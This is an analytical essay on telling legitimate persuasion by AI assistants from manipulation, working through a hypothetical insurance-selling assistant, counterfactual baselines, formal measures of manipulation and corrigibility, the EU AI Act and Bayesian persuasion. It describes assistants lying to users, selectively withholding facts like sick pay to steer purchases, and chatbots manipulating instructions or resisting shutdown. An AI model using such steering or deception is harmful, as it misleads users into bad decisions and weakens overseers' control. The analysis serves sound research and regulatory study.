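# Telling legitimate persuasion by AI assistants from manipulation: counterfactual tests and information design

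## Persuasion, manipulation and the insurance example

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which developers train to predict text using huge quantities of human writing, then train further on people's ratings of their answers. Users ask them about illnesses, investments, elections and purchases, and the answers change what users think and do. Much of this influence is the kind people want from a good adviser, but some of it may be manipulation, and the two are hard to tell apart.

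Conversations with AI models can change people's beliefs enough to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, lists an experiment in which talking to a model shifted people's beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for talking to another person. In a different experiment, conversations with a model lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, which is arguably a benefit. Many companies have also begun to place sponsored content in AI chats or run AI sales agents on their websites, so the AI giving advice may also be used to sell something.

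*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of leading models, uses a single definition for persuasion and manipulation and counts a significant change of opinion as success at both. By that measure, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 82.6% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 98.8%. These figures do not show whether the models used good arguments or tricks, because the measure considers only how much opinions changed.

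Two formal tools might distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. A counterfactual test compares the user's decision with the one she would otherwise have made. Information design, also known as Bayesian persuasion, is a branch of economics in which one party (the sender) chooses what to reveal to another (the receiver), who then decides. On a rival view, the distinction depends on the assistant's aims and the reasons it offers. Sceptics doubt that any precise line exists.

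### The basic terms

Influence, the broadest term, covers any effect of the assistant on what a user believes, wants or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into persuasion, coercion and exploitation. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion, such as a serious threat, leaves her no acceptable alternative. A coerced person usually knows what is happening and may be reasoning well when she gives in. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who sells water at a high price to a person dying of thirst in the desert. The sale leaves the buyer better off, but the seller has still exploited him.

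Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception is the special case of manipulation that produces a false belief. Manipulation doesn't require deception, since an adviser can play on a client's fears without telling her anything untrue. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell him about real recent crashes.

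Some authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. Others also use it for manipulation, because real conversations mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues, who use the broader definition, give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body.

Most uses of "manipulation" express disapproval. Manipulation is illegitimate influence, and the dispute is over what makes it illegitimate. Illegitimate influence can still be permissible in some circumstances. Few philosophers would condemn an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where the bomb is, though many would add that an honest method would have been better if one had been available.

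### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have mostly explained manipulation in one of three ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out in its 2026 revision. On the first account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) gives the best-known version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, but not guilt trips and nagging, where the target can see what the other person is doing. On the trickery account, a manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty: a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. Iago does all of this to Othello. This account also has trouble with nagging, because a parent who finally gives in and buys a child a phone need not be mistaken about anything.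 The pressure account starts from nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, and places manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. It explains little of what Iago does, and most of its proponents offer it only as an account of some manipulation.

No account of manipulation has won general agreement. Combining two of them to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers the cases, but does not explain why both count as manipulation. The philosopher Robert Noggle answers that both induce a mistake, because trickery produces a faulty state of mind and pressure produces a choice against one's own better judgement. Others, such as Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, deny that manipulation can be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. Research on AI tends to borrow from the first two accounts. *DISARM-ing the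 Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, describes manipulation as often covert and as using emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past a person's scrutiny.

### Why intention is a problem

Many of these definitions were made for people and depend on what the manipulator believes and wants. Deception, as usually understood, requires an intention to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. A human salesman often leaves evidence of this intention, such as signs that he had read the customer's file, knew the policy was useless to her, and wanted the commission.

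It is unclear whether a language model has any such belief or intention. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe an unsettled dispute between researchers who think models have the right kind of causal connection to the world to have beliefs or intentions about it, and others who think models have learned only patterns in the form of language. Models also make plausible false statements with no apparent purpose. Manipulative behaviour can arise without anyone planning it. Carroll and colleagues note that models can pick it up by imitating their training text, which includes novels and internet arguments full of manipulation. Training on human approval then rewards whatever people approve of, which may include a confident tone when the answer is wrong.

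One response is to drop intention and call any output deceptive if it leads to a false belief. Jones and Bergen object that this loses a useful distinction, because it groups a stray error about the price of a policy with a systematic sales pitch. They instead look for a pattern in behaviour. A system is strategically deceptive if it can give true answers, and does so when instructed or rewarded for it, but gives misleading ones when those are rewarded. Carroll and colleagues similarly ask whether one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, though they concede that researchers have no agreed way to measure this. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a less demanding definition, which counts influence as manipulative when the influencer disregards whether the method reveals good reasons to the target. A system may meet that definition even if nothing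 in it intends harm.

### The insurance example

A made-up case can be used to compare these ideas. An assistant advises users on whether to buy a policy that replaces their income during a long illness. The policy suits 30% of users. The other 70% already have enough protection, through an employer or savings, and would gain nothing from buying it. The assistant has seen the user's employment contract and bank statements, so it knows which group she is in. She knows only the 30% figure, and she buys if she thinks the chance that the policy suits her is at least one half. If the assistant says nothing, she doesn't buy.

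The assistant earns a commission on every sale, whether or not the policy suits the buyer. In practice, the commission would go to the company that runs the assistant, and that company would have trained it to sell.

In the first version, the assistant falsely tells every user that its analysis shows the policy is right for her, and the users all buy because they trust it. Seven in ten have wasted their money. The policy does suit the other three in ten, but they too bought it because of a false account of how the assistant reached its advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it subverts the person's own deliberation. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting belief or decision is bad for her. The buyers whom the policy suits have therefore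 suffered only process harm.

In the second version, the assistant says nothing false but selects which facts to give. The user's employer would pay her salary for a year of sickness. The assistant tells her how long serious illnesses last, how quickly most households run out of savings, and how little the policy costs per month, but it leaves out the sick pay. Gabriel and colleagues would not call this rational persuasion, because they count openness as rational persuasion only when it is full and non-selective. Jones and Bergen are less sure, and say there may be no bright line when facts are used selectively. Both positions have some merit. Every adviser has to leave things out, and a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate must still put one of them first. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to anyone who takes this as permission to select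 however they like. Passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man to shove his rival for a job out of the door. Selection can also be surprisingly profitable. A well-chosen rule for partial disclosure would sell the insurance to 60% of users, even if they all knew the rule.

In the third version, the assistant tells the user everything that bears on whether the policy suits her, including the sick pay. Three users in ten buy, and they are the three the policy suits. The assistant still influences them, since none of them would have bought had it stayed silent, and it still makes money from their purchases. So neither profit nor a changed decision is enough by itself to make influence manipulative.

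### Counterfactuals, priors and posteriors

"If the assistant had said nothing, she would not have bought the policy" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) presents the standard way of judging such statements, which owes most to the philosopher David Lewis. The method is to imagine the smallest change to the actual world that makes the "if" part true, then ask whether the "then" part would also be true. The past normally stays the same until just before the change. In the insurance case, that means keeping the user's savings, job and knowledge of the 30% figure, removing only the assistant's message, and letting events continue from there.

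The but-for test turns this into a test of causation, counting A as a cause of B only if B would not have happened without A. Courts use it widely, and the European Union's plans for regulating AI included a version of it. The 2023 draft quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues would have banned certain manipulative techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, causing "a decision that that person would not have otherwise taken", where significant harm was likely. Human choices are seldom so clear-cut, and Lewis later allowed for chance. On his revised view, the purchase depends on the message if its chance would have been much lower without the message. An assistant that raises a user's chance of buying from 5% to 60% has therefore made a difference, even though she might have bought anyway.

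In information design, a prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before she receives some piece of information, and a posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The user's prior that the policy suits her is 30%. How far a recommendation should change that probability depends on when the assistant would have made it. If the assistant recommends the policy only to users it suits, she should become certain that it suits her, but if it recommends the policy to everybody, her posterior should stay at 30%. Someone who knows the assistant's rule for what to reveal and updates in this way is called a Bayesian receiver. The lying assistant cannot sell to a Bayesian receiver, only to users who misjudge how it behaves.

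### Where the positions part

The result of a counterfactual test depends on the baseline, the alternative situation with which the user's actual decision is compared. If the baseline is an assistant that says nothing, the lying assistant and the fully open one look alike, since each leads people to buy who would not have bought. If the baseline is what the user would have decided knowing all the relevant facts, the open assistant changes nothing and the lying one misleads seven users in ten. A more demanding baseline is what she would decide after long thought under good conditions, but nobody can observe that. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for systems that recommend videos and posts. If the baseline is the user's original state of mind, a news service that informs her counts as having changed her for the worse. If it is the absence of the system, someone must decide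 whether that means a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed.

Redundant causes are a problem for any such comparison. Suppose that if the assistant had not lied to the user, a human broker would have told her the same lie the next morning. She would have bought the policy either way, so by the but-for test the assistant's lie made no difference to her decision. Philosophers call this preemption. In overdetermination, the assistant and the broker both lie to her and either lie alone would convince her, so removing one would not prevent the sale. Most people would still say that the assistant manipulated her. This may mean that the test needs repair, or that manipulation does not depend on making a difference to the decision.

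Another proposal counts influence as legitimate if it leaves the user's beliefs closer to the truth. By this test, the lie is illegitimate when told to the seven users whom the policy does not suit. But the policy does suit the other three, and the lie raised their confidence in that from 30% to near certainty, so in their case it counts as legitimate. Defenders of the proposal have to say which beliefs count, and whether they are judging a single conversation or the assistant's conduct towards all its users.

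Two assistants might send a user the same true message about an insurance policy, one to sell policies and the other because she needs to know. She ends up with the same belief about the policy and makes the same decision in both cases, so a test that examines only her belief and decision can't distinguish the assistants. Anyone who thinks only one of them manipulated her has to consider why each one sent the message. Philosophers who define manipulation as giving people bad reasons disagree on a related point. Some require that the manipulator regard the reasons as bad, while others require only that the reasons be bad. Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about this.

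## Comparing a decision with what the user would otherwise have decided

A counterfactual test does not depend on why an assistant sent its message, and the test's defenders regard this as its chief advantage. Researchers disagree about whether a language model has aims at all, but anyone can see what a user bought. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, similarly define safe behaviour by a system's actions and their consequences, so that testers can check for it without access to the system's internals or assumptions about its design.

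A company or regulator can also measure the assistant's effect by letting a random half of users talk to it, keeping the other half away from it, and counting the purchases in each group. Since only chance separates the groups, a large difference between them must come from the assistant. But the experiment measures only the average effect. If the assistant talks ten users into the policy and ten others out of it, total sales stay the same. The experiment also can't show what a particular user would have done alone, which matters a great deal to a user seeking compensation but less to a regulator deciding whether the assistant should be on sale.

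European law already uses this comparison. Consumer law forbids unfair practices that can lead people to buy things they would not otherwise have bought, and the final text of the EU's AI Act keeps a similar clause from its 2023 draft.

The test compares the user's decision, D, with D(B), the decision she would have made in some baseline situation B. If the two differ, the assistant's influence is suspect. Where decisions involve chance, the test compares probabilities instead. Suspect influence is not necessarily manipulative, and other evidence can help settle whether it is. Someone must choose B before the test can be applied.

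### Had the assistant said nothing

The silence baseline is the easiest to observe, and it handles some cases well. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form, and the assistant falsely adds that the law requires her to buy an insurance policy. If the assistant had not mentioned insurance, she would have finished the form and bought nothing, so the test correctly flags the purchase.

The test also wrongly flags an assistant that changes a user's decision by explaining an insurance policy fully and fairly. It misses some lies as well. If the assistant falsely tells a user that the policy would never pay out for her, she doesn't buy it, but she wouldn't have bought it if the assistant had said nothing either. The test would also miss the lie if a broker would otherwise have told it to her, because she would have been deceived even without the assistant.

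Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, ran into the first of these problems when he tried to define manipulation mathematically. He wanted to describe an AI that the people in charge of it can correct, which requires that it not reshape their values to suit itself. He compares the values people would probably have under the AI's actual policy (its rule for acting in every situation) with those they would have under a "null policy" of doing nothing. He also measures whether the AI has reduced their power, meaning how far their actions bring about what they value.

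Power in this sense is different from getting what one wants. Harms imagines a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and who orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, her meals are worth 70 on average. If a queen with random tastes ordered in her place, the meals would be worth about 13 on average by the first queen's values. The first queen's power is the difference, about 57. If the servants bring the dish she orders only 70% of the time, her power falls to about 31. If they ignore her orders and always bring her favourite by reading her face, she gets what she wants but her power is zero, because her orders make no difference.

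The full measure is:

manipulation = (1 + loss of power) ÷ similarity of values − 1

Similarity is 1 if the person's probable values are the same under both policies, and approaches 0 as they overlap less. An AI that takes away no power and changes no values scores 1 ÷ 1 − 1, which is zero. If a course in the history of philosophy reduces the similarity to 0.8, the AI that taught it scores 1 ÷ 0.8 − 1, or 0.25, even if the student is now better at getting what she wants, because the formula counts losses of power but not gains.

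Harms admits that this is a bad result, because his measure discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection. He knows of no better formula. The problem arises because learning facts can change what people want. A man who enjoys veal may lose his taste for it when someone tells him how farmers raise the calves, and that person has not manipulated him. Only a surface desire may have changed in this case, since he may have disliked cruelty all along. But a philosophy course can change what a student cares about most deeply, and an honest teacher would hardly regard that as a failure.

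A critic pointed out another defect in the null policy, and Harms accepted the criticism. An AI that must keep people's values close to what they would have been without it cannot protect them from anyone else. If a cult would have recruited the user in the AI's absence, warning her about the cult counts against the AI. The baseline is even stranger over long periods, because people would soon switch off an AI that did nothing and build a replacement. If the replacement would have brainwashed them, the measure rewards the original AI for doing the same.

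Harms suggests shortening the comparison by supposing that every minute the AI has a minuscule chance of freezing for that minute, and asking what the person would value if it froze now. An AI that had already helped her build defences against the cult would then no longer be penalised for them, because she would still have them during the frozen minute. The philosophy teacher would still be penalised, because her lesson shifts the student's values while she is giving it. Harms warns against building his formula into AI training and would rather train on carefully chosen examples of good behaviour.

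### Had she known the facts

The informed baseline handles teaching much better, because a person who learns the truth moves towards that baseline. The table applies both baselines to four possible assistants in the insurance example, assuming that users believe what the assistant tells them.

| What the assistant does | Users who buy | Decisions that differ from the silence baseline | Decisions that differ from the informed baseline |
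| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells everyone that the policy suits them | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Tells everyone all the relevant facts | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Says nothing | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Tells everyone that the policy is useless to them | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Judged against the informed baseline, the open assistant passes, but the false warning and the silent assistant both fail. Failing the silent assistant will seem right to anyone who thinks an adviser with access to a client's bank statements has a duty to speak, but it would be absurd to fail a calculator or a weather app for the same silence. Using this baseline therefore requires a separate account of when an assistant owes the user information.

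The test is most clearly wrong about the three in ten users who hear the lie and whom the policy does suit. They would have bought it with full information, so the test misses the process harm of being lied to. A defender can answer that the test should judge the assistant's conduct towards all its users, and that the assistant then fails because the policy doesn't suit the other 70%. This is a good answer for a regulator, but it leaves the three in ten with no complaint of their own.

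"All the relevant facts" must include only facts that somebody could have known at the time. If the user's employer goes bankrupt a month later and her sick pay disappears, a fully informed user would have bought the policy, but an assistant that honestly advised against it did nothing wrong. Someone must also decide how to present the facts. If the order in which the surgeon gives the survival and death rates changes what the patient chooses, there is no single decision that the informed patient would have made.

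### Had she thought about it for a long time

A user can know every relevant fact and still choose badly. Suppose she is awake at two in the morning, frightened by a friend's diagnosis. The assistant has told her about her sick pay, but it keeps bringing up the friend's illness, and she buys the policy. She already had full information, but a week's sleep and a talk with her sister might have stopped her. The reflection baseline catches this case, as well as nagging, because it compares her decision with the one she would have made after time to think.

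A test that compares a user's decision with what they would have decided after long reflection is too tolerant of bad methods that produce good results. Harms gives the example of a man who wishes that tomorrow he would want to exercise, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to make him want to. If the AI did so anyway, its action would pass the test, because he might have come to the same desire through long reflection. The test is also too strict about ordinary requests. Someone who asks for the nearest ice-cream shop may be doing something she would decide against after a month of reflection, but an assistant that gives her directions has not manipulated her.

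There may also be no fact about what she would decide on reflection, because her decision could depend on whom she talks to, in what order, and for how long. If she first hears from a widow whom insurance saved from poverty, and then from a man who wasted thousands on premiums, she may reach a different view than if she had heard from them in the reverse order. Her view might also keep changing for as long as she reflected. The baseline is well defined only if every reasonable way of reflecting leads to the same decision.

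Most routes of reflection would probably lead a user to the same decision about income insurance, because the question depends largely on sick pay, savings and the price. This is much less likely for decisions about having children or leaving a religion. Picking one route as the correct one would require knowing which conversations along the way were fair, which is what the baseline was supposed to settle. A more modest test would collect the decisions that reasonable routes lead to and flag only a choice outside that range. This avoids the circularity, but almost any influence would pass the test on the most contested questions, where several answers remain reasonable after reflection. Deliberative polls, which give a random sample of citizens evidence and time to discuss it, are the closest practical equivalent to this baseline, though their organisers still have to choose the speakers.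 The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that manipulation has a precise definition at all because of difficulties like these.

### Changing what the user wants

The tests so far hold the user's initial goals fixed and vary what the assistant does or what the user knows. The AI researcher Alex Turner proposed varying the user's goals too. He argues that if a shopper asks an AI for help and would end up with blue shoes whatever her taste, the AI has probably manipulated her. If the advice is honest, a shopper who prefers red shoes should still be able to choose them.

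By itself this condition is too strong. If the AI truthfully reports that the red dye is poisonous, almost everyone will choose blue. Turner's formal definition, which he calls non-obstruction, deals with this by counting only losses. Take a set S of goals that a person might have. For each goal P, let V(P, on) be the value she can expect to attain if the AI is on and she does her best to pursue P, and V(P, off) the value she can expect if it is off. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

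V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in S.

Suppose some insurance customers care mostly about security and others mostly about cash in hand. An assistant that describes the policy truthfully helps the first group and does not harm the second. An assistant that talks everyone into buying is obstructive, because it leaves the second group worse off than they would have been without it. The test still uses the AI's absence as the baseline, but a good teacher passes, because a teacher fails only if her students become less able to get what they want. Applying the test does not require knowing the user's true goal, since the condition covers every goal in the set. An AI that took control and perfectly carried out the user's present wishes would fail, because it would block most of the goals the user might come to have instead.

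Turner acknowledges that the definition judges an AI by its effects, regardless of how they come about. A friendly AI would count as obstructive if switching it on set off a bomb through some freak chain of events. An AI that killed everyone would not count as obstructive if a worse AI was about to destroy them anyway. The definition also depends on knowing how a person would act if she had different goals. Turner accepts that nobody can work this out for a real person, and offers the definition as a way to think about AI systems.

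He later suggested measuring how much a person can change the AI's own policy. The measure is based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Her score is the highest mutual information between her policy now and the AI's policy at some later time that any mix of policies open to her could produce. The score is two bits if she can reliably give the AI any one of four policies, and zero if the AI ends up with the same policy whatever she does. Persuasion need not lower the score, since she could have ignored the argument. Manipulation lowers it when it overrides her choice and produces the same result whichever policy she starts with.

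An AI can behave terribly and still score well. One that always did the opposite of what the user asked would get a high score, because her wishes would still determine its policy. So would one that killed her just before making the change she had requested.

One critic objected to a more basic feature of Turner's model, which is that the rules of the environment specify when manipulation has overridden the person. Whoever writes those rules must already know what manipulation is, and the AI is free to use any method they forget to include. The critic preferred to apply a counterfactual directly to the person's policy. The AI would be scored as though its actions could not affect her choice, so it would gain nothing by manipulating her. He conceded that his version was hard to extend beyond the simple case of a stop button. Turner replied that he had been proposing a measurement, not a solution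 to the whole problem.

Carey and Everitt examine a related method called causal indifference. An AI designed this way prepares for a shutdown instruction but plans as though its own behaviour could not affect how likely the instruction is. It therefore has no incentive to deceive the person about whether to shut it down, but it has no incentive to inform her either. An insurance assistant built on the same principle would have no reason to lie to the user or to mention her sick pay.

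Their own proposal replaces "inappropriate influence" with a condition the user must meet. Their example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping users talking. A user is vigilant if she asks the chatbot to shut down whenever she can expect, given her information and how the chatbot actually behaves, to be worse off if it continues. An acceptable chatbot must ensure that she is vigilant and must shut down when she asks. It must also be safe to shut down, so that it can't avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable.

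In the insurance example, a vigilant user declines whenever the policy is a bad bet. If the assistant recommends the policy to everyone, the recommendation leaves the chance that it suits a given user at 30%, so a vigilant user would decline. Users do buy, so the lying assistant fails the condition. But a user can decline too often and still count as vigilant, so the condition doesn't rule out an assistant that falsely warns everyone against buying.

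Carey and Everitt link Turner's idea to obedience and vigilance. They proved that an AI is non-obstructive across all changes in a person's goals and behaviour that leave her vigilance intact if and only if it obeys her shutdown instruction and ensures that she is vigilant. One of their examples shows why good results are not enough. A chatbot manipulates the user's instruction, works out what she wants, and then does the opposite of what she says. She gets the outcome she wanted, but if she wanted the chatbot to obey her, her utility is −1, compared with 0 for switching it off.

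Their conditions still permit some manipulation. The AI may influence the user's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters if it does enough good at the same time. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Their definition also includes the user's true utility, since vigilance depends on when she would be worse off. A tester could apply the definition without looking inside the AI, but would need to know what is good for the user, which is often harder to find out.

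### Article 5 of the AI Act

The AI Act includes a counterfactual test as one of several conditions for a ban. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, supplying or using AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when such a technique is intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The impairment must also cause them "to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

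A case therefore needs a forbidden technique, impaired judgement, a changed decision and significant harm. In its non-binding *Guidelines*, published in February 2025, the Commission treats impaired judgement and the changed decision as a single condition, and requires a plausible causal link from the technique through the distorted behaviour to the harm. An assistant that persuades openly uses no forbidden technique, so it does not meet the first condition, however many decisions it changes. The Act thus avoids the worst result of the silence baseline, but only because it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion mainly by the technique and the impaired judgement.

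The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* use more than one baseline. A passage on deception refers to behaviour that would not have occurred without exposure to the AI system or its deceptive content, which is close to the silence baseline. A later passage describes manipulation as usually covert, and as leading people to decisions they might not have made if they were fully aware of the influences on them. This resembles the informed baseline, although it concerns knowledge of the influence more than knowledge of the product. Elsewhere, the guidelines compare people's decisions with what they would normally have decided if nobody had subjected them to the manipulative technique.

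The last of these fits the wording of the Article best. It removes only the manipulative technique and keeps the assistant and its honest information, so a salesman's lie doesn't become acceptable because his brochure was accurate. An authority must identify the technique before it can make the comparison, so the comparison can measure the technique's effect but can't be what makes it manipulative.

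Authorities do not have to prove that a particular user changed her mind. The European Commission's guidelines use a test from consumer law, where it is enough that a practice is likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Courts use their own judgement about how that consumer would react and do not need statistics. This avoids having to establish what one user would otherwise have decided, but the test fits badly with an assistant that adapts its pitch to each user's fears. The guidelines therefore allow authorities to consider specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised. They also note that accurate information can mislead through its presentation, so an assistant that leaves out the sick pay could mislead a user even if everything it says is true.

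The ban doesn't require that any person intended to manipulate, so it can cover techniques that a system picked up in training. But purpose still matters, because the Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. Under the guidelines, these are techniques designed to undermine a person's free choice or objectively aimed at doing so, and incidental manipulation is excluded if the provider took suitable precautions. Investigators may therefore still need to show a pattern in the system's behaviour, which a changed decision doesn't establish.

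While the law was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that it should protect preferences as well as behaviour, because an AI system might change what someone likes now and affect her actions only much later, when nobody would connect the two. The final Article still refers to behaviour, although the guidelines count interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as a possible impairment. Franklin and colleagues also proposed that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and freedom from manipulation. The last requirement makes the definition circular if impaired decisions are used to identify manipulation.

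The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action over the practices the Act prohibits. The Commission widened its own enforcement of the Act on 2 August 2026, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists systems that manipulate people among the targets. An amending law published in July 2026 added a ban on apps that create fake nude images, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists harmful manipulation as a prohibited practice.

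The lying insurance assistant would meet most of the conditions. It deceives users, leaves them unable to make an informed decision, and sells to people who would not otherwise have bought. It is less clear whether the harm would be serious enough. The European Commission gives unnecessary insurance as an example of serious financial harm, but for systems that exploit older people's reduced mental capacities, which fall under a companion ban. A cheap policy that a healthy 35-year-old can cancel next month might not qualify, since the guidelines give less weight to short-lived and reversible losses. The assistant would still have manipulated her, and consumer law might forbid the lie.

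## Modelling the assistant's choice of what to reveal

An assistant can steer its users without telling them anything false. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask about the insurance policy, 30 have no protection against a long illness, 30 have sick pay from an employer but few savings, and 40 have savings that would last. The policy suits only the 30 with no protection. The assistant works out how long each user's savings would last and tells her. Sixty users learn that their savings would run out, and they buy the policy. The other 40 learn that theirs would last and that they don't need it. Everything the assistant tells them is true, but it has read their employment contracts and never mentions sick pay.

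A reviewer who reads one of these conversations will find nothing false in it, and may even be impressed if the assistant turns the customer away. The informed baseline flags the sale to a user with sick pay, but passes the same message when a user with no protection receives it. The fault lies in the assistant's disclosure rule, which determines what it reveals in each possible case. The rule gives the same message to users who need the policy and users with sick pay, although the assistant could have told them apart. The best reason for using information design here is that it lets us evaluate the whole rule.

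### The model

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model using a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, and must by law report the full results. The judge initially puts the chance that the defendant is guilty at 30%, and convicts if it reaches 50%. The insurance example has the same numbers, with the assistant as prosecutor and the user as judge.

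The state is the fact that matters for the decision, in this case whether the policy suits the user. The assistant and the user share a prior of 0.3 that it does. Before it meets her, the assistant chooses a disclosure rule, which gives the probability of each message in each state. Its most profitable rule is:

- if the policy suits her, always signal "suitable";
- if it doesn't, signal "suitable" with probability 3/7 and "unsuitable" with probability 4/7.

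"Suitable" stands for anything that has this pattern, such as the true statement that her savings would run out. The assistant must then follow its rule in every case, which economists call commitment. The user knows the rule, receives a message, works out her posterior and decides. If the message is "suitable", her posterior is

(0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough for her to buy. If the message is "unsuitable", her posterior is zero. Sixty per cent of users therefore buy, though they all know that the policy suits only 30% and that the assistant chose its rule to sell as many policies as possible.

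The laws of probability limit what the assistant can do, because her posteriors must average to her prior. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she expected the conversation to raise her probability on average, she should have raised it before the conversation began, as Little (2023) explains in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only limit, because some disclosure rule can produce any set of posteriors that averages to her prior. They also proved that the sender does just as well using only messages that recommend an action, so a long conversation is equivalent to "buy" or "don't buy" for predicting purchases.

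### When the sender gains

A graph shows why 60% is the maximum. The horizontal axis is the user's probability that the policy suits her, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the chance of a sale. The line stays at zero until her probability reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1 and stays there. A string stretched tightly over the line from the bottom-left corner to the top-right would rise straight to the top of the jump, then run flat. Economists call the string's path the concave envelope.

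Each point on the string is the average result of some mixture of posteriors. At the prior of 0.3, the string has a height of 0.6, which the assistant achieves by leaving 40% of users at a posterior of 0 and 60% at 0.5. The line is at zero there, because nobody buys if the assistant says nothing. The assistant gains from persuasion exactly when the string is above the line at the prior. Full disclosure leaves every user at a posterior of 0 or 1, so its average result is on the diagonal between the corners, at a height of 0.3.

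The assistant gains so much because the user's decision is all or nothing. If she bought cover in proportion to her confidence, the line would be a straight diagonal with the string lying along it, and no rule could raise average sales. A sender does best by staying silent if each further rise in confidence is worth less to him than the last, and by revealing everything if each is worth more.

Under the 3/7 rule, users who don't buy are certain that the policy is wrong for them, while users who buy are only just willing to. If the buyers were any keener, the assistant could have sold to a few more people with sick pay. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this with a car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't for them, which makes the remaining customers readier to believe him. Similarly, the assistant can persuade 60 users to buy because it honestly advises the other 40 not to. But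 these buyers would benefit from almost any further information, such as what they could learn by asking their employers about sick pay.

### Who benefits

The table compares the steering rule with silence and full disclosure. A decision is correct if the user buys a policy that suits her or declines one that doesn't.

| Disclosure rule | Users who buy | Correct decisions | Decisions that differ from the silence baseline | Decisions that differ from the informed baseline |
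| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say nothing | 0% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Steer with the 3/7 rule | 60% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Reveal everything | 30% | 100% | 30% | 0% |

The silence baseline flags steering most heavily, although half of the decisions it changes are improvements. The informed baseline gives steering and silence the same score, because steering replaces 30 missed purchases with 30 wasted ones. A user who buys at a probability of one half must regard the two mistakes as equally bad, so on average steering leaves her no better or worse off than silence.

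This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The largest share of users the assistant can get to buy is the prior divided by the probability at which users buy, so if they needed to be 60% sure, half of them would buy. Ispano (2023), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, finds that for any such threshold the receiver's expected payoff equals what she would get by sticking to her prior, so the sender takes the whole benefit of the information.

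No disclosure rule can make a Bayesian receiver worse off in expectation than silence, because she can always ignore the message. So if manipulation meant leaving people worse off on average than silence would, nothing an assistant revealed to a Bayesian user could count as manipulation. The model predicts how much the assistant will sell, but it does not distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

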